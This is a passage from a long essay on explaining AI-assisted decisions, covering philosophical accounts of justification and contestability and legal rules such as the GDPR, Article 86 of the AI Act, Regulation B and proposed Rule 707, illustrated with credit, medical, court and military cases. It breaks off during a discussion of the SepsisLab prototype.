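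Alice can't tell whether this advice suits her. She might agree with it if the algorithm predicted that chemotherapy would be unbearable or wouldn't keep her alive until the birth. But it might have recommended palliative care only because it had no information about the granddaughter. Even good evidence that the advice is right for her wouldn't be enough. Muralidharan and colleagues think that if Bob said, "Trust me, I've known you for thirty years," and was right about what she would want, he would still be making a decision that belongs to her.

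They conclude that Alice does not need to know how the algorithm reached its recommendation. They imagine another patient, Hal, for whom palliative care is the better choice. LIME shows that the algorithm recommended it largely because Hal plays badminton, which happened to correlate with palliative care in the training data. This doesn't help Hal decide whether to have chemotherapy, and might lead him to reject good advice. Hearing that chemotherapy often causes nausea and mouth sores would help him more, because he loves food and wouldn't want to spend his last months like that. They therefore propose a second AI system that writes arguments for the first one's recommendation, whether or not those arguments reflect how the first system reached it. The doctor checks the medical claims, and the patient checks whether the argument fits his values.

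This is a persuasive account of what Hal needs to make his choice, but what the recommendation adds is less clear. If the arguments about nausea and food are enough, he could have had them without the algorithm. If the recommendation deserves some weight of its own because the algorithm is usually right, then the badminton matters after all, since it suggests that the algorithm's record may be a poor guide to cases like his.

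The proposal also has a practical weakness, because a system that writes arguments for whatever another system recommends will write them for bad recommendations too. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations led people to follow good advice more often but did not help them spot bad advice. Having the second system argue for both treatments would be safer.

### Tom's place in the kidney queue

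Babic, Savulescu and colleagues extend this reasoning well beyond medicine. They argue that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a justification rather than an explanation. A justification is an acceptable ethical case for how a decision distributes benefits and harms. Their main example is Tom, who needs a kidney and learns that an algorithm has put him low in the queue. A LIME or SHAP score would be no use to him. The hospital should instead consider how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how much good life it would add. It might also rule out considering race and religion, whatever the consequences.

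They then describe a queue that would be very hard to justify. It contains 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health, and 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health. The white patients take the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues concede that someone might defend even this queue if a fair lottery had produced it, though they think a lottery is normally the wrong way to distribute kidneys.

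The lottery defence depends on how the queue was actually produced. A fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first only about once in $10^{29}$ draws, so anyone who saw this queue should conclude that something else produced it. The rule that race must never count is also about the process, so to tell Tom that the hospital kept it, someone has to know whether his place would have been different if he were white. A justification made up entirely of normative reasons may therefore still rest on facts about the model.

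In another of their examples, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, then finds that it is turning away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may be fine if the white patients really are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital's measure of sickness misses many sick Black patients. "We treat the sickest first" sounds equally good in both cases, and only an investigation of how the measure works can show which case this is.

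Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a system is not enough to make people trust it. Imagine a simple, readable algorithm for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it *less*. That is true, but it's a better argument for transparency than against it, because people should distrust this algorithm and would find it hard to learn about the sports car in any other way. (They acknowledge in a note that understanding can be a good reason for distrust.)

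### Explaining the decision, not the decider

Scott Robbins made a related argument in 2019. According to Babic and colleagues, he holds that we should ask for an explanation of a decision, not of the doctor or algorithm that made it. On this view, a surgeon who recommends an operation has to explain why it is a good idea, but doesn't have to describe what happened in her brain.

Robbins adds that if we already know which considerations would make a decision acceptable, we don't need machine learning to make it. Babic and colleagues disagree, because we can know which considerations should count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only university grades and entrance exam scores, and use a model to find the combination that best predicts success. This reply works well for two familiar numbers, but it doesn't help much with a mammogram, where nobody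 can list in advance every texture that should count.

The analogy with an appeals judge supports the same view. An appeals judge reviews the trial judge's stated reasons and ignores the trial judge's psychology, partly because the law often allows several ways to reach the same result, and partly because people may not know what really led them to a decision. If courts can review decisions this way, perhaps hospitals can too.

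But a trial judge takes responsibility for the stated reasons and officially decides the case on them. A hospital that writes its reasons after an algorithm has ranked Tom 57th is more like a clerk writing an opinion to fit a verdict someone else has already reached. Even if those reasons are excellent, nobody used them to make the decision.

Appeals courts also generally accept the facts as the trial court found them. This works because both sides have already had a chance to dispute the evidence at trial. Tom has had no such chance, so if his file lists the wrong blood group, a reviewer who assesses only the reasoning will miss the mistake.

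### Publishing the design

If individual outputs are hard to explain, an institution could instead explain why it built the system as it did. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose that institutions publish what people need to judge whether decisions made with an algorithm are justified. They illustrate this with a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. It would have to disclose:

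- the goals of the system, such as preventing attacks without turning away too many fans;
- how the developers turned these goals into something a computer can measure;
- how well the system performed, on what data and for which groups of people;
- proof that the stadium applies the same system to everyone.

Suppose the developers trained the system to be right as often as possible, so that wrongly turning away a fan counts as much as letting in a terrorist. Security experts could object that letting in a terrorist is far worse. They could also point out that if one visitor in a million is a terrorist, a system that never stops anyone will be right 99.9999% of the time. People can see this problem without looking inside the network, and an explanation of why it stopped a particular fan would not reveal it.

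Loi and colleagues conclude, more controversially, that if the design is justified and the institution applies the system consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including the wrong ones. A bank will sometimes refuse people who would have repaid, because the information needed for perfect predictions doesn't exist, costs too much or would be wrong to collect. The argument comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that the shares people receive are just if they result from just institutions applied impartially.

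An applicant might accept all this and still ask the bank to make an exception for her. Loi and colleagues answer with the example of a hospital that allocates a scarce life-saving resource by lottery. If the person in charge gives the resource to the head physician's son without entering him in the lottery, everyone else is treated unfairly. If everyone could have an exception on request, the lottery would no longer decide who gets the resource.

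This is a good answer to someone who simply wants better treatment than the rules give her, but it doesn't answer someone with evidence of a mistake. The bank can excuse errors that would be impossible or too expensive to avoid, but not an error that the applicant could correct in five minutes. Letting anyone correct a false record isn't favouritism, because the bank can apply that rule to everyone.

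### A sound system and a wrong decision

*Contestability* is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Huang and Grote use the word more narrowly, to mean giving the person information they can use as grounds to demand that the decision be revoked. This information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

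They distinguish this from justifying the use of a model as a whole, which is the job of developers and institutions. Someone who contests a single decision has to find the error herself, and the institution may prefer that she not find it. Three of their examples show how much a justification of the model's use can leave out.

Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank's automated system refuses her because, according to the bank's figures, her debts are too high for her income. Those figures are out of date. Even if the bank published a flawless account of the system's design, she would not learn of the error. An internal explanation might not help either, unless it included the wrong number. The simplest solution is to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

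Yaojun is a vegan, and a hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model is 95% accurate, and diet is a reasonable input because vegans often get less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The prediction is probably wrong for him, even though everything in the hospital's justification could be true. If he learns that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan, he has grounds to object, provided that he or his doctor knows enough medicine to see why this matters.

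Kenji is turned down for a job. He would have got it with another year's experience, but he would also have got it if he were white, and the employer mentions only the experience. An appeals judge who looked only at this reason would find nothing wrong with it. A model can treat groups similarly on average and still treat one person differently because of race, so comparing error rates across groups might not expose the problem either.

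Even if there is evidence that race made a difference, the employer may have a defence. Loi and colleagues point out that developers sometimes use information about race to make predictions fairer, for instance by equalising error rates between groups. But Kenji can't ask for that defence until he has the evidence.

Yaojun and Kenji need to know what the model would have done if certain facts about them had been different, rather than how it works internally. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people choose a limited number of these what-if questions and put them to the model themselves, so that the employer can't select only the flattering answers. A case worker who knows the field could help, since Behm might not have realised that his illness had anything to do with a personality test.

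Answering applicants' questions would cost money, and the number of questions has to be limited because enough answers can reveal private data or let someone copy the model. Applicants with more time and better connections might also learn to game the system. Still, these drawbacks seem acceptable for decisions about jobs and mortgages, and answering questions is much more feasible than explaining the model's internal workings to every applicant. It probably won't help when the input is an image, because a patient can't ask a sensible question about a texture she has never noticed.

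### Do people explain themselves any better?

All these demands may seem unfair. When a human manager rejects someone, we usually accept a sentence or two of reasons and don't ask how the manager's brain produced the decision. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that demanding more of algorithms is a double standard, because human decisions are opaque too. People often rely on hunches, get their own motives wrong and invent respectable reasons afterwards.

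There is good evidence that people do this. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues on what they call *choice blindness*. Participants saw photographs of two faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had *not* picked, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

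Peters accepts these results but denies that people and machines are equally opaque. When people give a reason, they also tend to commit themselves to it. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will face criticism if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, so she has an incentive to make her future decisions fit what she said. Her stated reason can then become her real one. An explanation from a method like LIME has no such effect on the model. If LIME attributes a prediction about reoffending to age when the model was using ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity until someone intervenes.

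In follow-up experiments, participants who had defended a face they had not chosen tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. In another study, researchers misled people about their own ratings of a political statement. Many then defended the opposite view, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

This shows that explaining a choice can make people stick to it. It doesn't quite show that people go on to apply their stated reasons to new cases, which Peters's argument requires. Someone who defended choosing a face by praising its smile might choose that face again without caring about smiles in general. Peters supports the claim about new cases by observing that people seldom accuse one another of acting against their stated reasons. But this is weak evidence, because rejected applicants rarely see how a recruiter treated anyone else.

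The reply also concerns future decisions. If a recruiter rejected April because of her race but told her it was for lack of experience, April gains nothing when the recruiter consistently judges later applicants on experience, because she still has a false explanation of her own rejection.

Peters's argument is more useful for deciding who should give the reasons. A bank can commit itself in the way Peters describes, even if its model can't. If the bank tells applicants that it refuses loans when debts exceed half of income, people can hold it to this rule, and the bank can check whether the model's outputs comply. A reason generated automatically by separate software doesn't commit anyone unless someone takes responsibility for it.

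Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard directly, arguing that in some situations we should require more transparency from algorithms than from people. There are at least two good reasons to agree. A biased recruiter affects the people who apply to one firm, while many firms may use the same biased model, so one hidden fault can exclude someone from a whole line of work. Models are also easier to test. A firm can rerun a model on April's application in seconds with only her race changed, but nobody can make a recruiter forget the application and read it again that way. If people could be tested as easily and reliably, we would probably expect more of them too.

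This supports asking which facts made a difference, rather than asking for a complete internal explanation. People often answer this question badly, and models make it easier to investigate.

### Losing in court

Explanations can also make people feel better about decisions that go against them. A press release from November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales:

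| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Explanations seem to have raised trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. This fits one reason Babic and colleagues give for owing people a justification, which is that giving one acknowledges their dignity even if it changes nothing else.

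The general explanation reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one. If courts want people to feel respected, they may therefore be able to achieve most of that with the general explanation, which is much easier to produce. Fewer appeals could also be good, since pointless ones cost the losing side money and delay other people's cases.

But the same result can count against giving explanations. Participants couldn't know whether the imagined ruling was correct, so the study can't show that explanations discouraged only hopeless appeals. Suppose that 1,000 people lose in court, 100 of them wrongly, and that explanations reduce the share who appeal from 50% to 40% in both groups. Explanations then prevent 90 hopeless appeals, but also 10 by people who should have won. Babic and colleagues warn about justifications that merely placate people, and a court that judged its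 explanations by how few people appealed would have an incentive to write such justifications.

An explanation that helps people judge their own case should make those who lost rightly appeal less often, without making those who lost wrongly appeal less often too. Researchers could test this by putting a mistake in some of the imagined rulings, such as a date the participant can tell is wrong. An explanation of how the AI works in general would probably do badly on this test, even if it made people feel respected, because it wouldn't mention the date.

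## Which kind of explanation does the law ask for?

Several laws already require explanations of decisions made with AI. Some require an explanation of how a model used a person's data, others require the decision-maker's reasons, and a few require evidence that the system is reliable.

| Rule | What it covers | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15 (EU) | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | The model's logic, in plain terms |
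| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Administrative law in Europe | Decisions by public authorities | The authority's reasons |
| Regulation B (US) | Refusals of credit | The factors that actually counted |
| Exemption for clinical software (US) | Software that advises clinicians | A basis that the clinician can review |
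| Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 (US) | Machine output offered in court without an expert | Proof of reliability |
| Law of armed conflict | Attacks | The commander's reasons, given the information available |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

A woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

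CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least when no human takes part and the effects are serious. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this entitles CK to know the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data, in a concise, easily understood form. This right is mainly meant to let people contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

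The Court of Justice also said that a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise or intelligible. An expert advising the court in Vienna had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value the agency had assigned to each fact about her, and a year of scores so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but it held that a company can't refuse to explain a process because the process is complex.

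For a credit profile like CK's, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. For example, if she learned that she would have got the contract at another address, she would know what to dispute without seeing the formula. The GDPR therefore requires an explanation of the model's logic, but not of its internals.

Because of the word "actually" in this judgment, a company that gives excellent reasons for a refusal has not complied if it reached the refusal in some other way. Even a true list of factors may be inadequate, since lenders that apply quite different principles can give an applicant identical SHAP scores.

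Making sure that an explanation is true is harder. The Vienna court pointed out that a company could send false information, and it had reason to worry because the agency had sent CK a very good score despite the refusal. The Court of Justice replied that the agency has to explain any difference between that score and the profile that led to the refusal. If the agency thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much CK may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

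This division of labour is sensible because CK could do little with a formula, but an expert working for the authority could use it to check the explanation she received. But it depends on authorities having the time and skill to check explanations, and on people being willing to persist. An Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to get her explanation when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025.

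### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right is of little use to someone like April, the applicant whom an AI system left off its shortlist. If Herbert reads and considers the shortlist before rejecting her himself, the decision probably isn't based solely on automated processing.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, partly fills this gap. *Article 86*, as currently published by the AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

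Under Article 86, which doesn't mention the model's logic, Herbert's company would have to tell April what the system did, what part its shortlist played and what else counted against her. That is mostly an explanation of how the company relied on the system, and Herbert could give much of it himself. He would have more trouble if the shortlist was all that counted against her, because the main element of the decision would then be a ranking he can't explain.

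The European consumer organisation BEUC wants a broader reading of Article 86. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the judgment in CK's case should also guide how the article is interpreted, since both concern "meaningful" explanations. BEUC thinks people should be told what the system is for, which data it used and how it reached the outcome. They should also be told enough to notice if the company never validated the system or had no effective human oversight.

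The legal argument for this reading is not very strong. Both provisions use the word "meaningful", but this proves little because the GDPR applies it to "the logic involved", while Article 86 applies it to the system's role and the elements of the decision. BEUC's practical argument is better. The AI Act also lets people complain to a supervisory authority if someone has broken its rules, but a person who doesn't know whether anyone tested the system can't tell whether they have grounds to complain.

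Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already provides that right for some decisions. But Article 86 still covers decisions in which a human takes a real part, and there are a great many of them.

Article 86 doesn't help the woman the radiologist recalled. It covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, whereas a mammography tool is normally high-risk because it is a medical device. The GDPR right probably doesn't help her either, because the radiologist made the decision. She would have to rely on medical law and on the hospital's willingness to talk to her.

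### Is Article 86 in force?

Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but perhaps nobody can use it yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies. A week earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed parts of the Act, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, but according to the text on EUR-Lex, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027.

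However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company could argue that no Annex III system is legally "high-risk" before December 2027, and that Article 86 therefore applies to none of them until then. An applicant could reply that the Annex III list already exists and that Parliament and the member states could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. It is hard to predict which argument a court would prefer.

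The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps using an old scoring system without such changes might therefore never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

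### Parent A and the municipality

Public authorities in Europe had to give reasons for their decisions long before they used AI. Danish municipalities, for example, have to compensate parents for earnings they lose by staying at home to care for a child with a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". Suppose Parent A applies for this money and the municipality refuses because the child's illness isn't serious enough.

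The municipality could explain its refusal in two ways. In a *legal explanation*, it would connect the facts to the law by naming the child's illness, stating what makes an illness serious under the statute, and showing how this one fails to meet that standard. In a *causal explanation*, it would describe the process that produced the refusal. This could include the activity of neurons in the caseworker's brain or, if an AI system drafted the decision, the system's inputs and weights.

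Some administrative lawyers argue that authorities owe people only the legal explanation, whether or not they use AI. Municipalities have never had to include a scan of the official's brain when they refuse an application. Such a scan wouldn't help Parent A anyway, because even a perfectly accurate one might not show that the illness fails the legal test. On this view, an algorithm's inner workings are equally irrelevant, and the municipality must explain how its staff used the output and what biases the data contained.

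Holding people and machines to the same standard fits the law in several countries. Germany requires authorities to state the essential facts and legal grounds of written decisions, and France has a similar rule for many decisions that go against people. Britain has no general duty to give reasons, but particular statutes often impose one, and serious decisions call for fuller reasons. None of these rules requires an authority to make its software transparent. Using the same standard also keeps the municipality fully responsible, so it can't tell Parent A that the computer decided.

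The comparison with brain scans is a little too simple, though, because decisions also have ordinary psychological causes, such as a caseworker's dislike of people from a certain part of town. Parent A would rightly want to know about that. Danish law also requires the stated reasons to set out the grounds for the decision correctly, and checking this requires knowing something about how the decision came about.

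Whether the legal explanation is enough depends on what went wrong. Suppose the AI system learned from cases decided before doctors understood how serious the child's illness was. Parent A would read in the letter that the illness doesn't qualify, and could answer with a statement from a specialist. Nobody would need to know how the system had learned its mistake. Suppose instead that the system drafts more refusals for parents from one part of town, and that the caseworker can always find a legal ground for them. Each letter would look fine by itself. To discover the problem, someone would have to compare many cases, or change the address in a file and run the system again.

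The second kind of problem is more likely when the law leaves room for judgement. If a benefit goes to everyone under 18, the applicant's age completely explains the decision. If it depends on whether an illness is "serious", in a close case there may be good legal reasons for either answer. Those reasons can show that the refusal was lawful without showing what decided the case. European law partly reflects this, since authorities with more discretion generally have to give fuller reasons.

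### What American agencies have to explain

In the United States, an agency usually has to show a court that its action was not "arbitrary and capricious", which includes giving a reasonable explanation for it. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that agencies can do this even if they use machine learning. Coglianese and Lehr distinguish *fishbowl transparency*, which lets the public see what the government is doing, from *reasoned transparency*, which requires the government to say why.

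"Transparency and Algorithmic Governance" argues that the law mostly requires reasoned transparency, which an agency can provide by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. For example, an agency that used a model to choose which factories to inspect could explain that it wants to prevent accidents, that the model predicts accidents from past inspection records, and that the model finds dangerous factories more often than inspectors did on their own. American courts tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, so they are unlikely to ask what each weight in the model does.

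This is a reliance justification in legal form. It works well for inspections, because a factory owner has no right to be left off the inspection list and the inspector will look at the machines before punishing anyone. It works less well when a decision directly takes something away from a person. For example, an agency that stopped a disabled man's home care could describe its model's purpose and accuracy without saying anything about his case.

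Critics also object that predictions nobody can explain undermine respect for persons. For example, an official might tell a mother that a very accurate system predicts she will neglect her child, but that nobody can say why. She would have to take the prediction on faith, unable to correct it, argue with it or learn from it. This objection applies even if the system is right, so better test results would not answer it.

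The objection is most convincing when the state predicts what someone will do and treats her accordingly. Like the moral arguments for a right to explanation, it supports telling the mother which facts about her counted, but not necessarily how the model combines them. It may also be a reason not to make some predictions at all. If the main fact against her is that she grew up in care herself, a clear explanation would show her how the agency is treating her unfairly, but wouldn't make the treatment any fairer.

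American courts have also dealt with opaque scores by asking for reasons separate from the score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, although the tool's developer keeps its method secret. The score may not determine the sentence, and the judge must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence.

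Wisconsin's rule protects defendants from a sentence based on a score alone, because other factors must be enough to justify it. But the rule doesn't require the judge to explain how the score affected the sentence. If the other factors are enough, the judge didn't need the score to justify the sentence, yet the score may still have raised it from four years to six. The other factors may then justify a six-year sentence without explaining why this defendant got one.

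### Refused credit

American lenders face a more specific rule. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles someone who is refused credit to learn the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

The official interpretation of the regulation says that the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must list these factors even if the applicant can't see what one of them, such as the age of her car, has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

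Regulation B therefore requires creditors to state accurately which factors mattered in the model's decision, and very little else about its logic. This is enough to expose some mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, but it often won't tell the applicant what to change.

The interpretation also suggests how a lender can pick out the principal reasons. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. With some invented numbers:

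| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 20 | 5 |

Here the lender would put debt first and income second. The method is easy to apply to a traditional scorecard, which gives each factor separate points and adds them up. A neural network doesn't keep separate points, so the lender needs something like SHAP, whose results depend on its settings. The regulation is from the 1970s, and its demand for specific reasons fits the readable models of that time much better than opaque ones. That gives lenders another reason to try a readable model first.

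### Software that advises clinicians

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including a lot of software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that gives recommendations to clinicians. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

In its guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA considers whether a clinician would have the information needed for such a review. The agency recommends describing in plain language what data the software uses, how its method works in general and how well it did in validation studies. A program that recommends a drug and shows the relevant test results and treatment guideline could qualify, because the doctor can read the guideline and apply it to the patient.

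A company whose software can't meet the exemption's condition can still sell it, but has to go through the FDA's ordinary process for devices, which is largely about showing that a product is safe and effective. The exemption doesn't ban opaque tools or give anyone a right to an explanation. The law partly treats a basis that doctors can review as an alternative to evidence for regulators, so software that leaves more of the judgement to the doctor needs less approval in advance.

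(Mammography tools have no such choice. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so the FDA would regulate the radiologist's tool as a device even if it explained every mark perfectly.)

This arrangement makes some sense, because the experiments on reliance suggest that explanations help most when people can use them to check the answer, which is close to what Congress asked for. But the exemption depends on what a clinician is *able* to review. In a busy clinic, doctors may accept a recommendation without opening the guideline beside it, and then neither the regulator nor the doctor has checked the software thoroughly.

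### Evidence in court

Reliability is the central question in Rule 707, a proposed addition to the rules of evidence for American federal courts. The committee responsible for those rules released the proposal for public comment in August 2025. The rule would apply when a party offers a machine's output as evidence without calling an expert witness, for example when a lawyer presents an AI system's finding that two recordings contain the same voice.

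Under the proposal, a judge could admit such evidence only if it met the standard that already applies to expert testimony. The output would have to help the court, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the facts of the case. Simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers, would be exempt.

Rule 707 would require more than a good overall record, though not an explanation of how the system works internally. If the voice software had an excellent record with clear recordings but the case involved a crackling phone call in a rare dialect, the lawyer would have to show that the method works for recordings like that one. This is the reference class problem. The opposing lawyer would have good reason to raise it, and the judge would have to settle it.

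The proposal also shows why reliability is a natural demand in some settings. A jury that hears voice evidence only wants to know whether the voices match. Someone refused by a bank also wants to know how to change the result and whether they were treated with respect, so it would be a mistake to copy the reliability standard into every other area of law.

### The reasonable commander

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Courts judge such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In the *Galić* case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable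 use of that information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

This standard concerns the commander's reasons. A commander who hits a school because of a mistake nobody could have discovered in time has not necessarily broken the law, but one who ignores a warning may have, even if the warning later turns out to be wrong. When an AI system recommends the target, its output is part of the information available to the commander. Whether it was reasonable to rely on that output depends on how well the system had performed in similar conditions, how old its data was and what else the staff could have checked.

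Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, has warned that AI support can erode the human judgement this standard depends on. Weighing civilian lives against military advantage isn't a calculation, and a commander who receives recommendations very quickly has little time to do it properly. The standard itself could also weaken. If most commanders come to accept recommendations after a glance, a court that looks to ordinary practice might conclude that doing so is reasonable.

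Some lawyers want to restore explainability as a requirement for military systems of this kind. A commander who can see why a system marked a building can more easily doubt it. But the most useful explanation may be quite simple. Learning that a building is on the list because of a ten-year-old satellite image would give a commander a very good reason to look again, without any knowledge of what happens inside a neural network. A requirement to show the source and date of the evidence for each target would be much easier to meet than a requirement to explain the model, and armies could introduce it sooner.

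The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows how many explanations a single attack can call for. It killed about 120 children during the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In that war, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The causes of the school strike are still disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September.

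If the press reports are right, investigators need to know how old the intelligence was, who saw the warnings and why they dismissed them, and what checks the staff made before accepting a target. They could establish this from records and interviews. They would need to examine the AI itself only if it had misread good information, and none of the reported causes depends on such an error.

### Who has the evidence?

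Most of these rules place the duty to explain on whoever makes the decision, who often lacks the information to do so. The phone company that refused CK knew only that Dun & Bradstreet had rated her badly. EU law handles this problem quite well. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The duty to explain then falls on the agency, which knows how it calculated the score.

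Article 86 of the AI Act works differently, because only the organisation that uses the system has to explain. The Act does require vendors of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limitations, but the Digital Omnibus postponed that requirement until December 2027. Until then, an employer could receive a request for an explanation under Article 86 without having any right under the Act to the vendor's information.

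Teachers in Houston had the same problem when their school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to decide whether to keep employing them. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers go ahead with their claim that this denied them due process, because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The judge didn't think SAS had to reveal its secrets, but if a fair procedure was impossible without those secrets, the district would have to stop using the scores this way.

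It is right to put this burden on the public body. A vendor may be entitled to keep its method secret, but a public body doesn't have to buy a product it can't justify using. Vendors may also disclose more to avoid losing customers than they would under any right of access.

Vendors lack information too. Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. A full explanation needs information from both the vendor, which knows how it trained and tested the model, and the user, which knows what inputs the model received on a particular day and what people did with the output.

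The best time for a hospital, bank or ministry to solve this is before it signs a contract, because the vendor has much less reason to agree once a patient or applicant has complained. The buyer can insist on the test results and the definitions behind them, which would have helped hospitals that bought the Epic sepsis model. It can also require the vendor to keep each version of the system, so that someone can later rerun a disputed case with one fact changed.

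## Can a decision be explained without explaining the AI behind it?

A hospital that can't get a vendor to explain its tool can still arrange the work so that the final decision rests on reasons a doctor can give herself. Buijsman proposes this for high-stakes decisions in general. Nobody can yet explain opaque systems properly, so a strict duty to explain them would amount to a ban. He would instead require people to be able to explain the *decision*, and use AI only for tasks that leave them able to do so. This counts against any system whose output is nearly the same as the decision, such as "reject this applicant", even if a person checks it.

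Buijsman illustrates the proposal with a sepsis tool, a breast screening trial and an insurer. In all three, the AI influences the decision more than his descriptions suggest.

### A tool that suggests tests

As Buijsman describes it, the sepsis tool suggests possibilities to consider and tests to run, but doesn't diagnose the patient. The doctor orders the tests and makes the diagnosis. If the family asks why she started antibiotics, she can point to a high lactate level and a high white blood cell count without mentioning the tool.

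The tool is SepsisLab, a prototype that Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023). They built it after interviewing six clinicians who had used Epic's sepsis model and come to ignore it. One said the model's alerts came three or four hours after doctors had recognised the sepsis themselves. The clinicians wanted help deciding what to do next.

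But SepsisLab also displays a risk score for the present and for the next four hours, so the doctor sees something very close to a diagnosis before she makes her own.

The way the tool chooses tests matters too. If it gives a patient a probability $p$ of sepsis, its uncertainty is

$$e=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 when $p$ is 50% and 0.14 when $p$ is 2%. The tool recommends tests if its uncertainty is above a threshold, and ranks them by how much each would reduce that uncertainty. On past patient records, the model's AUC was 0.79 with no lab results, 0.89 with a well-chosen tenth of them, and 0.90 with all of them.

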